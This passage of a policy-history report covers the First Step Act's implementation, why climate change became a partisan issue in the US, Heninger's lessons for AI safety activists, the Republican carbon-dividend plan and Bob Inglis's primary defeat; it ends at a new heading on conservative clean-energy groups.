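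That approval may still protect the law. In August 2025 the Bureau of Prisons trained all its staff on how to make the most of home confinement (Bureau of Prisons 2025). Under a rule that took effect on September 30, 2026, prisoners can now start earning credits before they reach their assigned prison (IANS 2026). Eren and Dershowitz (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Congress to fix the law's wider shortcomings. The bureau has also set up an office to run the Act, which reports directly to the bureau's director (Bureau of Prisons 2026). Loyalty to Trump may explain some of these changes, but several courts had also already found that the old rule on credits went beyond the statute.

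The law has been harder to carry out than to defend. Auditors looked at nearly 30,000 people who had earned enough credits to move from prison to a halfway house or home confinement during nine months of 2024. The Bureau of Prisons had failed to apply all the credits for 71 percent of them, according to BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026). In May 2026 the Justice Department's inspector general found significant problems in how the Bureau used $1.23 billion of First Step Act money, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

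The concession on current prisoners has also limited their chances of early release. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, 6 to 3, that people sentenced under the old gun rule cannot use the change as grounds for early release. Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026) attacked the principle behind such rulings, so at least the libertarian wing of the alliance is still arguing for further reform. Other conservatives want less reform. Five days after the Reason article, a fellow at a Georgia think tank warned against the "siren song of decarceration" in The Hill.

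### What the alliance left behind

The alliance left no lasting shared organization of its own. Civil rights groups and conservative leaders signed separate sets of letters. Many of the reform groups met in the fall of 2018 to hear from congressional staff, but the meeting was about a single bill. FAMM and #cut50, the groups most comfortable with both parties, predated the alliance.

The alliance also relied on expertise its members already had. Rollins had led a think tank that worked on prisons for more than a decade, Nolan had been recruiting conservatives since the 1990s, and Ring had written sentencing law. The campaign gave such people access to a president and, in Hopwood's view, gave former prisoners a say for the first time, which probably made them more effective advocates. The accounts of the act's passage describe no program for training successors.

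Hopwood worried that partisanship would also distort how reformers judged officials. A national association of defense lawyers had given an award to Sally Yates, a former deputy attorney general who became a hero to many Democrats for defying Trump. In office, Yates had opposed shortening many current prisoners' drug sentences and had overruled recommendations for clemency. Hopwood argued that if reform groups honor officials for their stand on an unrelated issue, they lose one of their few ways to hold federal prosecutors accountable.

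## How did climate change become a partisan issue, and could it have gone otherwise?

Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on environmental spending in 1990, but now disagree about climate change more than almost any other subject. Researchers have blamed fossil fuel companies, Democratic leaders, the cost of cutting emissions and the general sorting of American politics into two camps. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, also blamed environmentalists for allying with only one party. The split was probably not inevitable, since several other rich democracies avoided it, but there is little evidence that American environmentalists could have prevented it by themselves.

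### How far apart did the parties move?

In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that the country spent too little on the environment. Republican concern then rose faster than Democratic concern, closing the gap by the end of the 1980s. In 1990, more than 70 percent of each party wanted more spending. Over the next 20 years, Republican support fell steeply while Democratic support hardly changed.

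Climate change followed a similar course. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, most Republicans in 2001 still thought that human pollution was warming the planet. Congress divided even more sharply. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group, has scored members' votes since 1970, with 100 as a perfect score. In this table, the 1970 Senate averages come from IFLScience's *Republican Senators Vote Against the Environment and Public Health*, and the 2017 averages come from Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

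| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public who blame warming on human pollution, 2001 | 52% | 72% | 20 |
| Public who blame warming on human pollution, 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 |
| Average LCV score in the Senate, 1970 | 29 | 44 | 15 |
| Average LCV score in the Senate, 2017 | 1 | 93 | 92 |

In LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*, Democratic leaders in the House averaged 99 and Republican leaders zero. These scores overstate the division, because LCV leaves out most measures that both parties support and counts votes on non-environmental subjects such as voting rights. Some of the growth in the gap, though probably not most of it, may also be due to LCV choosing more partisan votes over time.

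In *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, Kennedy and Pula (2026) found that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans blamed human activity for climate change when they could also answer that they were unsure. The Republican figure was 20 percent in 2016, so the gap has widened because more Democrats now hold this view. Republicans also differ by age, with 48 percent of those under 30 saying the federal government does too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

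Ignorance doesn't explain the partisan gap on climate change. McCright and Dunlap analyzed ten Gallup polls in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011) and found that Democrats with more education were more likely to accept the scientific consensus, but among Republicans the effect of education was weaker or negative.

### Was it the oil companies or Al Gore?

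The best-known explanation is organized opposition to climate policy. Oil and coal companies joined manufacturers in 1989 to form the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against such policy. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before closing in 2001. Conservative think tanks took industry money and published reports arguing that the science was uncertain and that action would damage the economy. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, committees began inviting similar numbers of skeptics and mainstream climate scientists to testify. DeSmog's *Americans Now More Politically Polarized On Climate Change Than Ever Before* (2016), which reports on work by McCright, Dunlap and a colleague, attributes the widening partisan gap partly to such campaigns. On this account, the companies could rely on Republican politicians and commentators to reach voters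 for them.

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think this explanation overlooks how Republican voters react to Democrats. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), they combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democratic leaders became more prominent in climate news. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more skeptical of it.

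*Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute essay, argues that voters heard little from organized skeptics. Deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages in the news cast doubt on the science. Democratic messages were much more common, and at least 90 percent of them supported climate science or climate policy. Al Gore, a Democrat and former vice president, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. The following year he featured in more than half of Fox News's stories about climate change.

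George Marshall, founder of the communication group Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that oil companies and libertarian think tanks may not have created denial alone, but "they certainly did a damned good job of priming the narrative vacuum." Counting messages also treats them as equally persuasive, whereas Marshall argued that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist full of caveats.

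Merkley and Stecula's experiment is good evidence that hearing from the other party can repel people, and it fits Benegal and Scruggs's finding that Republicans respond best to a correction from their own side. But a quarter of news articles is not a negligible share, and counting articles doesn't measure lobbying or donations. Merkley and Stecula also allow that the denial campaign may have strongly influenced Republican officeholders. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since industry may have influenced politicians while Gore's prominence helped to influence voters.

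### Did climate policy simply cost one party more?

Reducing emissions threatens the main business of oil, gas and coal companies, much of which is in Republican-leaning states. These industries split their political contributions 56 to 44 in Republicans' favor in 1990 and 75 to 25 by 2008. Republicans could also support early climate agreements at little expense. The 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the first President Bush backed, set no binding limits on emissions. On this view, the parties agreed on climate policy only until it imposed costs.

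Local costs alone don't seem to explain the partisan split, which should then be much wider in places that depend on fossil fuels. Bergquist (2019), in *Environmental Politics in a Polarized America*, estimated opinion in every state from the late 1970s to 2016 and found that regional differences shrank while Democrats and Republicans moved apart in every state. New Mexico is a major oil producer, but its two Democratic senators averaged 94 on LCV's latest scorecard. Florida produces hardly any oil, but its two Republican senators scored zero. Costs may still matter through national donors, and Bergquist found that economic tradeoffs have become more important to people's environmental views.

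A broader explanation is that the parties were separating on nearly everything. In *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, the political scientist David Karol found that party affiliation has had a steadily growing influence on the environmental scores of members of Congress since the late 1970s. Quartz's *What it will take to get Republicans and Democrats to agree* summarizes his findings, including that no single event started the divide. Politicians took clearer positions, and voters and allied groups followed them, which pushed politicians further. Neighbors and friends may then sustain the divide. In a statistical study of American climate opinion, the econometrician Jan Magnus found that social pressure mattered much more than the media.

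But general sorting can't explain why the environment became such an extreme case. In a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues, the choice between protecting the environment and developing energy tied with government health care for the widest party gap. Something about the issue itself, or how people fought over it, made the division worse.

### Heninger's case against the environmental movement

Heninger's 2024 report, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, attributes the division to choices that particular people made. He relied on a 2021 Pew survey that asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. In seven of them, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, the left and right did not differ significantly. The gap in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country. Yet people in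 France and South Korea see about as much conflict between their parties as Americans do, so strong partisan conflict does not have to extend to climate.

Conservative ideology did not require climate change to become a partisan issue. President Reagan called the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement," and the Senate ratified it unanimously. Newt Gingrich, who led the Republicans to victory in 1994, had once belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group.

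According to Heninger, climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democrats, especially Gore, who had led congressional hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won endorsements from groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics, including the Sierra Club. Two legislative defeats followed.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit very little carbon. The administration offered exemptions to win over particular industries, and each concession encouraged others to ask for one. Congress instead passed a much weaker tax on gasoline. Supporting the BTU tax hurt some members in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40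 years.

In 1997 the Senate declared unanimously that it would not support a climate treaty that restricted developed countries but not developing ones. Gore then flew to Japan to save negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, which restricted only developed countries. Clinton signed the treaty but never submitted it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the public debate found no overall change in support for action, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

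*Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarizes Heninger's central claim that environmentalists neglected Republicans who were still receptive, and that this neglect and the flawed proposals then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity. He noted that even in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate skepticism, so advocates might still have gained influence at the others.

### What he advised the AI safety movement

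In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger compared AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not yet decided what to think. He drew several lessons:

- **Work with both parties at the same time.** Heninger considered this the most important lesson. It includes recruiting or persuading congressional staff and think tank analysts on each side.
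- **Keep doing so after an issue starts to polarize.** Gore, for example, might have made his documentary less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain.
- **Avoid badly designed bills.** Opponents can campaign against them for years.
- **Stay out of unrelated disputes.** More people agree with a group about the environment than agree with it about the environment and abortion.
- **Look for local issues.** People are less likely to know where their national party stands on these, so unusual partnerships are easier.
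- **Be honest about uncertainty.** Advocates should also keep claims about facts separate from claims about policy.

Heninger warned against learning too much from one case. He blamed fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but he focused on environmentalists because activists for other causes can control similar choices.

### What survives the criticism

A critical reader reviewed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference and would have recommended rejecting it. The reviewer agreed that it documented the polarization well and found the case against Clinton and Gore somewhat compelling. But the reviewer saw very little support for the claim that environmentalists could have built relationships with congressional Republicans and conservative think tanks, and none for the claim that they had worked exclusively with one side.

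The reviewer also objected that Heninger treated one explanation as established after ruling out the others, without specifying what environmentalists should have done or showing that it would have worked. Environmentalists could hardly have produced a Republican equivalent of Al Gore. Conflict may have been unavoidable once policies threatened fossil fuel companies' profits, because each side was powerful enough to win over a major party. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported serious action.

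The criticism of the neglect claim is largely right. Some prominent Republicans supported environmental policy, as Bergquist recounts. The first President Bush helped pass major amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990, and McCain advocated federal climate policy until he ran for president in 2008. This supports Heninger's belief that some Republicans were receptive. But the parties kept moving apart during McCain's advocacy, so a few prominent allies were evidently not enough. Heninger's timing is also doubtful for Congress, where Karol found that party influence was growing more than a decade before the energy tax.

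The comparison with other countries is still some evidence that people's choices made climate change partisan, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of the seven countries without a significant partisan gap produce little oil, gas or coal. Their conservative parties may have supported climate action because it threatened fewer of their donors and voters, rather than because environmentalists there were more skillful.

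Heninger's criticism of the two proposals is more convincing. A tax that treated nuclear power worse than solar was hard to defend as climate policy, and the Senate had announced in advance what kind of treaty it would reject. His main advice, to cultivate staff and analysts in both parties, is reasonable even if his history is wrong. Doing so is unlikely to make polarization worse, and it would leave a movement with some trusted experts if polarization came anyway.

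### Did polarization actually hurt climate policy?

Some participants in debates about AI safety strategy doubt that polarization over climate change did much harm. They say that climate policy has support across parties in most countries, and that other obstacles to implementing it matter more. One argued that polarization mattered less for climate change than it would for a problem only governments could solve, because climate change has proved easier to solve than people feared, without much government intervention.

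Heninger's strongest evidence of harm in the United States concerns policy. Congress passed most of the country's major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s and far fewer afterward. Some decline was natural because the basic framework was already in place, but that does not fully explain the drop, since Heninger also counted major amendments. General gridlock does not fully explain it either, because Curry and Lee found that Congress still enacts at least as much legislation by volume as before.

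Executive policy has also become less stable. Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush abandoned it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Bergquist provides more rigorous evidence from the states, using close elections to isolate the effect of party control between 2000 and 2017. She found that narrowly elected Republican governors and legislative majorities reduced enforcement of the Clean Air Act.

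A single party can still pass a large law. Democrats enacted the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 without any Republican votes, and it included historic spending on clean energy. According to LCV, Republicans gutted those provisions in 2025. Holding out for Republican votes might have produced a more durable law, or it might have produced no law at all.

Partisanship's effect on public opinion is less clear than Heninger suggested. He argued that it had not made the cause more popular, but his data ended in 2021 or earlier. Gallup now finds that 44 percent of Americans worry a great deal about climate change, up from 25 percent in 2011 and close to the record of 46 percent. The share of Republicans who do has fallen to a low of 6 percent, so the increase came from Democrats and independents. Polarization did not prevent this increase, though it may not have caused it.

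The evidence suggests that public attention was not the only cause of the partisan split over climate change, which weakens the objection that any issue will polarize once it becomes important enough, whatever advocates do. Partisans did separate during the Kyoto debate, just as news coverage surged. References to politicians also grew from about a quarter of climate coverage around the time of Kyoto to more than half in 2014, according to Merkley and Stecula's essay for the Breakthrough Institute. But the phrase "climate change" became no more common in books between about 1990 and the mid-2000s, while the parties were separating, though books are a crude measure of public attention. Left and right also still agree on climate change in some countries, which makes it hard to believe that attention always divides people.

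### What would separate choice from structure?

Records from about 1988 to 1996 would be the most useful evidence. If environmentalists' choices were decisive, their archives and those of Republican offices should contain invitations that the movement ignored, or show that think tanks were undecided until industry approached them. If the conflict was unavoidable, the archives should show that environmentalists sought Republican support and failed to get it.

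The order in which Republican legislators changed their votes would also help test the two explanations. If costs drove the split, legislators from oil and coal districts should have changed first, and the others later under pressure from their party. If Heninger is right, the largest shifts should have followed the fights over the energy tax and Kyoto, and Republicans with close ties to environmental groups should have shifted less.

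Canada and Australia are fairer comparisons to the United States than France or Japan, because they also have large fossil fuel industries. Researchers could look there for provinces and states with similar industries but different political alliances. If conservatives kept supporting climate policy where environmentalists had worked with them early, that would be much better evidence that political choices mattered than comparing whole countries.

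## Why did senior Republicans' support for a carbon tax not win votes in their party?

The former officials who proposed a carbon tax in 2017 were among the most respected Republicans, but they were asking members of Congress to vote for a new tax. Conservative groups had spent years making such votes politically dangerous, and the former officials had no influence over those groups. Climate change was also a partisan issue by then, so any action on it would have been difficult. Still, some Republicans have worked on climate change for years without ruining their careers. Even Bob Inglis, the best-known Republican said to have lost his seat over the issue, probably didn't lose it for that reason alone.

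### A tax with the money handed back

James Baker and George Shultz, who had each been secretary of state and secretary of the treasury, released *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends* in February 2017. Their co-authors included Henry Paulson, a Treasury secretary under George W. Bush, and two economists who had chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, Martin Feldstein under Reagan and N. Gregory Mankiw under George W. Bush. Ted Halstead, who had founded New America, ran the Climate Leadership Council, the organization behind the plan.

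The plan had four parts, which the Council later set out in more detail in Climate Leadership Council's *The Four Pillars of Our Carbon Dividends Plan*:

- **A rising tax.** Fossil fuel companies would pay $40 for each ton of carbon dioxide. In the later version, the rate would rise each year by 5 percent more than inflation.
- **Equal dividends.** The government would return all the net proceeds to Americans in equal quarterly payments.
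- **A border adjustment.** Importers would pay for the carbon emitted in making their goods, so that foreign factories gained no advantage.
- **Fewer regulations.** Congress would remove carbon rules that the tax made unnecessary.

In *A Conservative Case for Climate Action*, Feldstein, Halstead and Mankiw (2017) called it the perfect time for a carbon tax. President Obama had left what they described as a "grab bag of regulations," and the plan offered Republicans something to replace them with.

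The Council estimated that a family of four would receive about $2,000 a year. This was plausible, since Scientific American's *Republicans Offer to Tax Carbon Emissions* put the revenue at about $194 billion, or roughly $600 per person. At $40 a ton, $2,000 covers the tax on 50 tons of carbon dioxide, so a family would gain if its purchases caused less than that. LSU Law's *The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax* puts the carbon tax on gasoline at about 40 cents a gallon.

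This table shows two invented families of four, assuming that companies pass the whole tax on to customers and that neither family cuts back.

| | Suburban family | Rural family with long drives |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline, at 40 cents a gallon | 900 gallons: $360 | 1,800 gallons: $720 |
| Electricity and heating, at $40 a ton | 10 tons: $400 | 18 tons: $720 |
| Everything else they buy, at $40 a ton | 18 tons: $720 | 20 tons: $800 |
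| Total cost | $1,480 | $2,240 |
| Dividend | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Result | $520 better off | $240 worse off |

Most families would probably receive more from the dividend than the tax would cost them, because everyone receives the same amount and wealthier households tend to use more energy. But people who drive long distances could lose money, and many of them live in districts that elect Republicans.

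Opponents usually talked about the cost alone. During a 2018 debate, Representative Steve Scalise of Louisiana said a carbon tax would raise a family's expenses by $1,900, as The New American reported. Even if he was right, a family of four would have gained about $100 after receiving the dividend in the Council's plan, though a couple receiving only $1,000 could have lost money. In 2024 Rep. Ryan Zinke's office warned in a press release of a "total income loss of more than $40,000" for a family of four, but its list of costs included no dividend and gave no time period.

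### Many endorsements, few votes

The senior Republicans who wrote the carbon tax plan lobbied White House aides the week they released it. *The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax* (Stone, 2017) praised the effort but gave it "a snowball's chance in a forest fire" with the White House or the Republican Congress.

Outside Congress, support grew quickly. WRI's *"Carbon Dividend" Proposal Offers Bipartisan, Pro-Market Approach to Climate Change* listed ExxonMobil, BP, Shell, General Motors and PepsiCo among the Council's founding members. Ford, Microsoft and ConocoPhillips later appeared on the list. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The Climate Leadership Council's Carbon Dividends Plan*, 3,554 economists, including 27 Nobel laureates and four former Federal Reserve chairs, signed a statement supporting carbon dividends. *The Economic and Business Case for Bipartisan Climate Policy* (Halstead,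 2019) presented the idea to the House committee that writes tax law. When the Council relaunched the plan in 2020, its *Bipartisan Climate Roadmap* carried endorsements from BP's chief executive and Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary.

The House never voted on the plan, but it passed three nonbinding resolutions that called a carbon tax harmful to the economy. The first passed 237 to 163 in 2016, before the plan existed, and no Republican opposed it. The second passed 229 to 180 in July 2018, with six Republicans against. Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for a similar tax, took this as a sign that the party was shifting. But in 2024 the vote was 222 to 196, and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was the only Republican opposed, the Washington Examiner reported.

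The 2018 vote was also a test for the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan group that Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, had helped found. Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?* reported that the caucus could have defeated the resolution if its members had voted together. Only four of its 43 Republicans voted against it.

A few Republicans did sponsor carbon taxes around this time. Curbelo was about to introduce one when the House voted in 2018. That November, Fitzpatrick, Francis Rooney of Florida and Dave Trott of Michigan backed a bill to tax carbon and return the money as dividends. Senator Jeff Flake of Arizona and a Democrat introduced a companion bill in December. The National Wildlife Federation's *New Bipartisan Senate Bill Offers Innovative Model for Pricing Carbon* (2018) described it as the Senate's first bipartisan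 carbon price in nearly a decade. Flake and Trott were due to leave Congress within weeks.

### Why famous names carried so little weight

In *A Conservative Plan to Combat Global Warming* (2017), Feldstein lists his co-signers' former posts and explains that he cited them "to emphasize the level of conservative support." Similarly, YCCD Action's *A Climate Plan That Puts America First*, written by a group of young conservatives, quotes Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, praising Shultz as one of the great statesmen of the 20th century, though McConnell never took up Shultz's carbon tax.

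One explanation is that Baker and Shultz had retired and, unlike serving members who followed their advice, could not lose a primary. Benegal and Scruggs suggested that dissent persuades people partly because it could hurt the speaker, and Baker and Shultz had little to lose. But retirement can't be the whole explanation, because most of the politicians who signed Right on Crime's principles had also left office, and their signatures helped.

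The two groups of signers had different kinds of authority. Right on Crime recruited people who helped decide what counted as conservative, including Grover Norquist, the anti-tax activist, and Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council. Baker, Shultz and Paulson had run government departments. They could vouch that the plan was good economics, but on taxes the party listened to Norquist, whose organization, Americans for Tax Reform, has long opposed any form of carbon tax. It urged House members to vote for the 2024 resolution and issued a "key vote alert," a warning that a group is watching how members vote.

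In Steven Teles's terms, opposition to new taxes was an anchored position, unlike support for tough sentencing, because groups were ready to punish anyone who retreated from it. Scalise has introduced a version of the resolution in every Congress since 2013, which gives anti-tax groups a regular chance to identify dissenters.

Many officeholders had also signed a pledge from Americans for Prosperity, part of the Koch network, which later lobbied for the First Step Act. Signers promised to oppose any climate legislation that increased government revenue overall. The Council's plan returned all the money, so a signer could have supported it without breaking the pledge. But that legislator would have had to explain the distinction to primary voters, while an opponent could attack them just for supporting a carbon tax.

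Republicans also needed the bargain less than its proponents hoped. Once Trump took office, his administration could start removing climate regulations without giving Democrats a tax in return. The original plan also offered fossil fuel companies protection from climate lawsuits, but House Republicans are now pursuing that protection separately, according to Gustin's *Congressional Republicans Aim to Shield Fossil Fuel Companies From Climate Lawsuits* (2026). Stone noted that the concession on regulations also made the plan unacceptable to many leading environmentalists.

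The Council's own survey, reported in *See Our Bipartisan Climate Solution*, found that Republican voters favored carbon dividends by two to one. But a sponsor's poll about a policy that pays voters is a poor guide to how they will react after months of advertisements against it. Even if the support was real, few of those voters were likely to choose a candidate because of it, while anti-tax groups were organized to oppose candidates who backed the tax.

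### Did climate change cost Bob Inglis his seat?

Inglis represented a safely Republican district in South Carolina. He came to accept climate science after seeing researchers' data on a trip to Antarctica, according to Inside Climate News' *Outgoing Rep. Bob Inglis Still Touting Revenue Neutral Carbon Tax*. Rosen (2009) reported in *Republican lawmakers back carbon tax (yes, that's right)* that in May 2009 Inglis and Flake, then a House member, became the first Republican lawmakers to introduce a carbon tax. Their tax would have started at $15 a ton and risen to $100 over three decades, with equal cuts to payroll taxes.

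The following month, Inglis voted against the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits. He thought it was too complicated and would hurt American manufacturers. House Republican leaders showed no interest when he offered them his tax swap instead. "It's the t-word," he explained in Mother Jones' *Confessions of a Tea Party Casualty*.

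In the June 2010 primary, Trey Gowdy, a county prosecutor, won 40 percent of the vote and Inglis 27 percent, according to The Green Papers' *South Carolina 2010 Midterm Election*. Gowdy won the runoff two weeks later by 71 percent to 29.

Inglis had given conservatives several other reasons to reject him. In 2007 he had opposed President Bush's troop surge in Iraq, and in 2008 he had voted for the $700 billion bank rescue known as TARP. He had told constituents to turn off the broadcaster Glenn Beck and had voted to reprimand a fellow South Carolina Republican for shouting "You lie!" at President Obama. He also refused to call Obama a socialist, visibly disappointing voters who asked him to. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* named the bank rescue his "biggest sin," ahead of Iraq and climate change. The conservative magazine The American Spectator called him "Bailout Bob."

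Inglis's 2008 primary helps to separate these causes. His opponent, an Environmental Protection Agency employee, considered him vulnerable on Iraq and the environment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*. Inglis won with relative ease, so opposing the surge was not enough to defeat him. But that opponent raised less than $30,000, while Gowdy expected to have raised close to $400,000 by the end of March 2010 (Roll Call, 2010). The primary also came before both the bank rescue and the carbon tax bill, so we can't use it to tell which of the two did more damage.

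The election results of two of his colleagues are more revealing. Flake sponsored the same carbon tax but had voted against the bank rescue, and Arizona Republicans nominated him for the Senate in 2012. Gresham Barrett, another South Carolina congressman, had voted for the rescue and lost the Republican runoff for governor by 65 to 35 on the same day Inglis lost. This isn't proof, because the three men ran in different races and Flake was well known for opposing government spending. But it makes the bank rescue more likely than the carbon tax to be the main cause of Inglis's defeat. The carbon tax probably added to the impression that he had drifted from the party.

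### What happened to other Republicans who took the risk?

Eight House Republicans voted for the cap-and-trade bill that Inglis opposed, and it passed by only seven votes. Critics circulated a poster of their faces and called them the "Cap-and-Tax 8." The table combines the primary results in Inside Climate News' *Thriving Political Careers for GOP's Turncoat "Cap and Tax 8"* with the results of two primaries held after that article appeared.

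| Member | 2010 primary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Bono Mack, California | House | Won with 71% |
| Mike Castle, Delaware | Senate | Lost to a Tea Party candidate |
| Mark Kirk, Illinois | Senate | Won |
| Leonard Lance, New Jersey | House | Won with 56% against three opponents |
| Frank LoBiondo, New Jersey | House | Won with 75% against two opponents |
| John McHugh, New York | None | Left to become secretary of the Army |
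| Dave Reichert, Washington | House | Advanced to the general election |
| Christopher Smith, New Jersey | House | Won by about two to one |

Only one of the seven who faced primary voters lost, even though the Tea Party movement was defeating Republicans it considered too moderate that year. This is the closest thing to a systematic check on the Inglis story, but the sample is small, and most of these members represented moderate places where the vote was relatively safe. Republicans who expected to lose over cap-and-trade presumably voted against it, so the low rate of defeat doesn't mean there was no danger.

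The six Republicans who opposed the 2018 resolution didn't lose primaries afterward either. Curbelo and Mia Love of Utah lost to Democrats four months later. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida was already retiring, and Rooney and Trey Hollingsworth of Indiana later chose not to run again. Fitzpatrick kept his seat until November 2026, when he lost to a Democrat two years after winning by 13 points (WHYY, *Blue wave in Bucks*, 2026). His opponent attacked him for avoiding public town halls and not standing up to Trump on tariffs and gas prices (Associated Press, *Democrat Bob Harvie wins election to U.S. House*, 2026).

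The Republicans willing to defend a carbon tax tended to come from competitive districts, where that position could appeal to moderates. In a bad year for the party, these members lose their seats to Democrats whatever they think about climate change. The Republicans who remain are mostly those who never supported the tax.

Democrats who supported cap-and-trade may have fared worse. *Cap-and-Trade Hurts Democrats* (2010), from the free-market think tank CEI, counted about 30 House Democrats who had voted for the bill and lost that November. But 211 Democrats had voted for it, and their party lost 63 seats that year in a weak economy. Mooney's *Refuting A Big Election Lie* (2010) objected that such claims confuse correlation with causation. To show that the vote mattered, researchers would have to compare Democrats who voted for the bill with Democrats from similar districts who voted against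 it.

Fear of losing a primary may influence legislators even when few of them lose over climate. Fowler (2026), in *A tumultuous congressional primary season closes with record departures and defeats*, found that close to 100 members of the current Congress would not return, partly because of record primary defeats. A legislator who sees colleagues losing for any disloyalty has reason to avoid giving a primary opponent another example of it.

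### John Curtis and climate policy without the tax

In 2021, Representative John Curtis, a Utah Republican, founded the Conservative Climate Caucus to educate Republicans about climate policy and promote laws consistent with their values. He won a Senate seat in 2024 after defeating a Trump-endorsed primary opponent. Utah is one of the most Republican states, so Curtis can't have won by appealing to swing voters.

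But he had avoided the tax. He was not among the six Republicans who opposed the 2018 anti-tax resolution, and he usually says his goal is affordable, reliable and clean energy. The Conservative Climate Caucus had 66 members in October 2026, while only one House Republican had opposed the anti-tax resolution two years earlier. Joining a caucus is much easier than defending a tax, so these numbers don't precisely measure how politically risky the cause was. They do show that many Republicans considered it safe to be associated with climate change as long as nobody could say they supported a carbon tax.

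The label also put off some Democrats. Seven voted for the resolution in 2018, including Kyrsten Sinema, and ten did in 2024, including Ruben Gallego. Both were running for the Senate in Arizona at the time. Republicans' dislike of climate policy does little to explain these Democratic votes, so it was probably not the only obstacle.

Opponents can also call other policies carbon taxes. The PROVE IT Act would have the government measure the emissions from making various goods, and some of its supporters hoped this would help American manufacturers compete with dirtier foreign ones. Yet CEI's *The House passes anti-carbon tax resolution* called the bill carbon tax legislation. *Dems join Republicans to pass anti-carbon tax measure* (Dumain, 2024) reported that even the idea of charging for the carbon in traded goods remained politically toxic. ClearPath and similar groups promoted technology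 instead, which gave opponents less to attack.

Republican support for climate policy has been limited even when no tax is involved. The Conservative Climate Caucus could not stop Republicans from cutting the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits in 2025, though 21 House Republicans had argued for keeping them. Joining the caucus has been politically safe partly because members have to do so little. Davidson and Cama (2026), in *Conservative climate movement faces a blue wave wipeout*, found that the caucus's leaders had been unable to campaign on climate. One of its vice chairs was instead publicizing an award from a group that supports fossil fuels.

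The caucus also stood to lose members in the 2026 midterm elections. Eleven were in close races, and 15 more were retiring, had lost primaries or were seeking other offices. Curtis told Deseret News that members in vulnerable seats were simply more likely to talk about climate. Alex Flint, a former Republican Senate aide who runs the Alliance for Market Solutions, which has promoted carbon taxes to conservatives, agreed that such members would lose because of a Democratic wave, not because of climate. Both men have an interest in saying this because they want more Republicans to take up the subject, but the 2010 primaries and Fitzpatrick's defeat support their view.

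### Did aides and experts pay a price too?

Nobody seems to have tracked the later careers of the congressional aides, economists and think tank analysts who worked on carbon taxes. Elections make it fairly easy to see when a politician's career ends, but there is no public record of an aide not getting an interview.

The available examples provide little evidence about the risk to someone starting out. Feldstein and Mankiw were Harvard professors whose jobs didn't depend on Republican approval. Flint found a role outside government, but this doesn't show whether a Republican senator would have hired him again. After losing his seat in Congress, Inglis stayed in the field by leading a group that promotes conservative climate policy.

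When a member of Congress loses an election, the aides lose their jobs too, whatever their own opinions. If most Republicans who want advice on carbon pricing hold swing seats, their aides will be out of work more often than aides to members in safe seats. Some may find jobs with other Republicans, but few of those offices will need someone who knows how to design a carbon tax.

Specialists can reduce this risk by learning skills that remain useful after a particular policy fails. The Climate Leadership Council has moved in this direction. According to the encyclopedia article *Climate Leadership Council*, it now has a center on climate and trade whose co-chairs include Charlene Barshefsky, President Clinton's trade representative, and James Connaughton, who advised George W. Bush on the environment. An analyst who learned to calculate the carbon in imported steel for the 2017 plan could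 do similar work on tariffs for officials who would never vote for a carbon tax.

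## What did conservative clean-energy groups gain by talking about innovation?

They gained regular access to Republican offices and helped train a few Republican energy specialists. They may also have helped save federal tax credits for nuclear and geothermal power in 2025, when Republicans cut those for wind and solar. But ClearPath, the most prominent of these groups, had picked technologies that many Republicans already liked, so it's hard to tell how much its arguments added.

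### A case for cheaper clean energy

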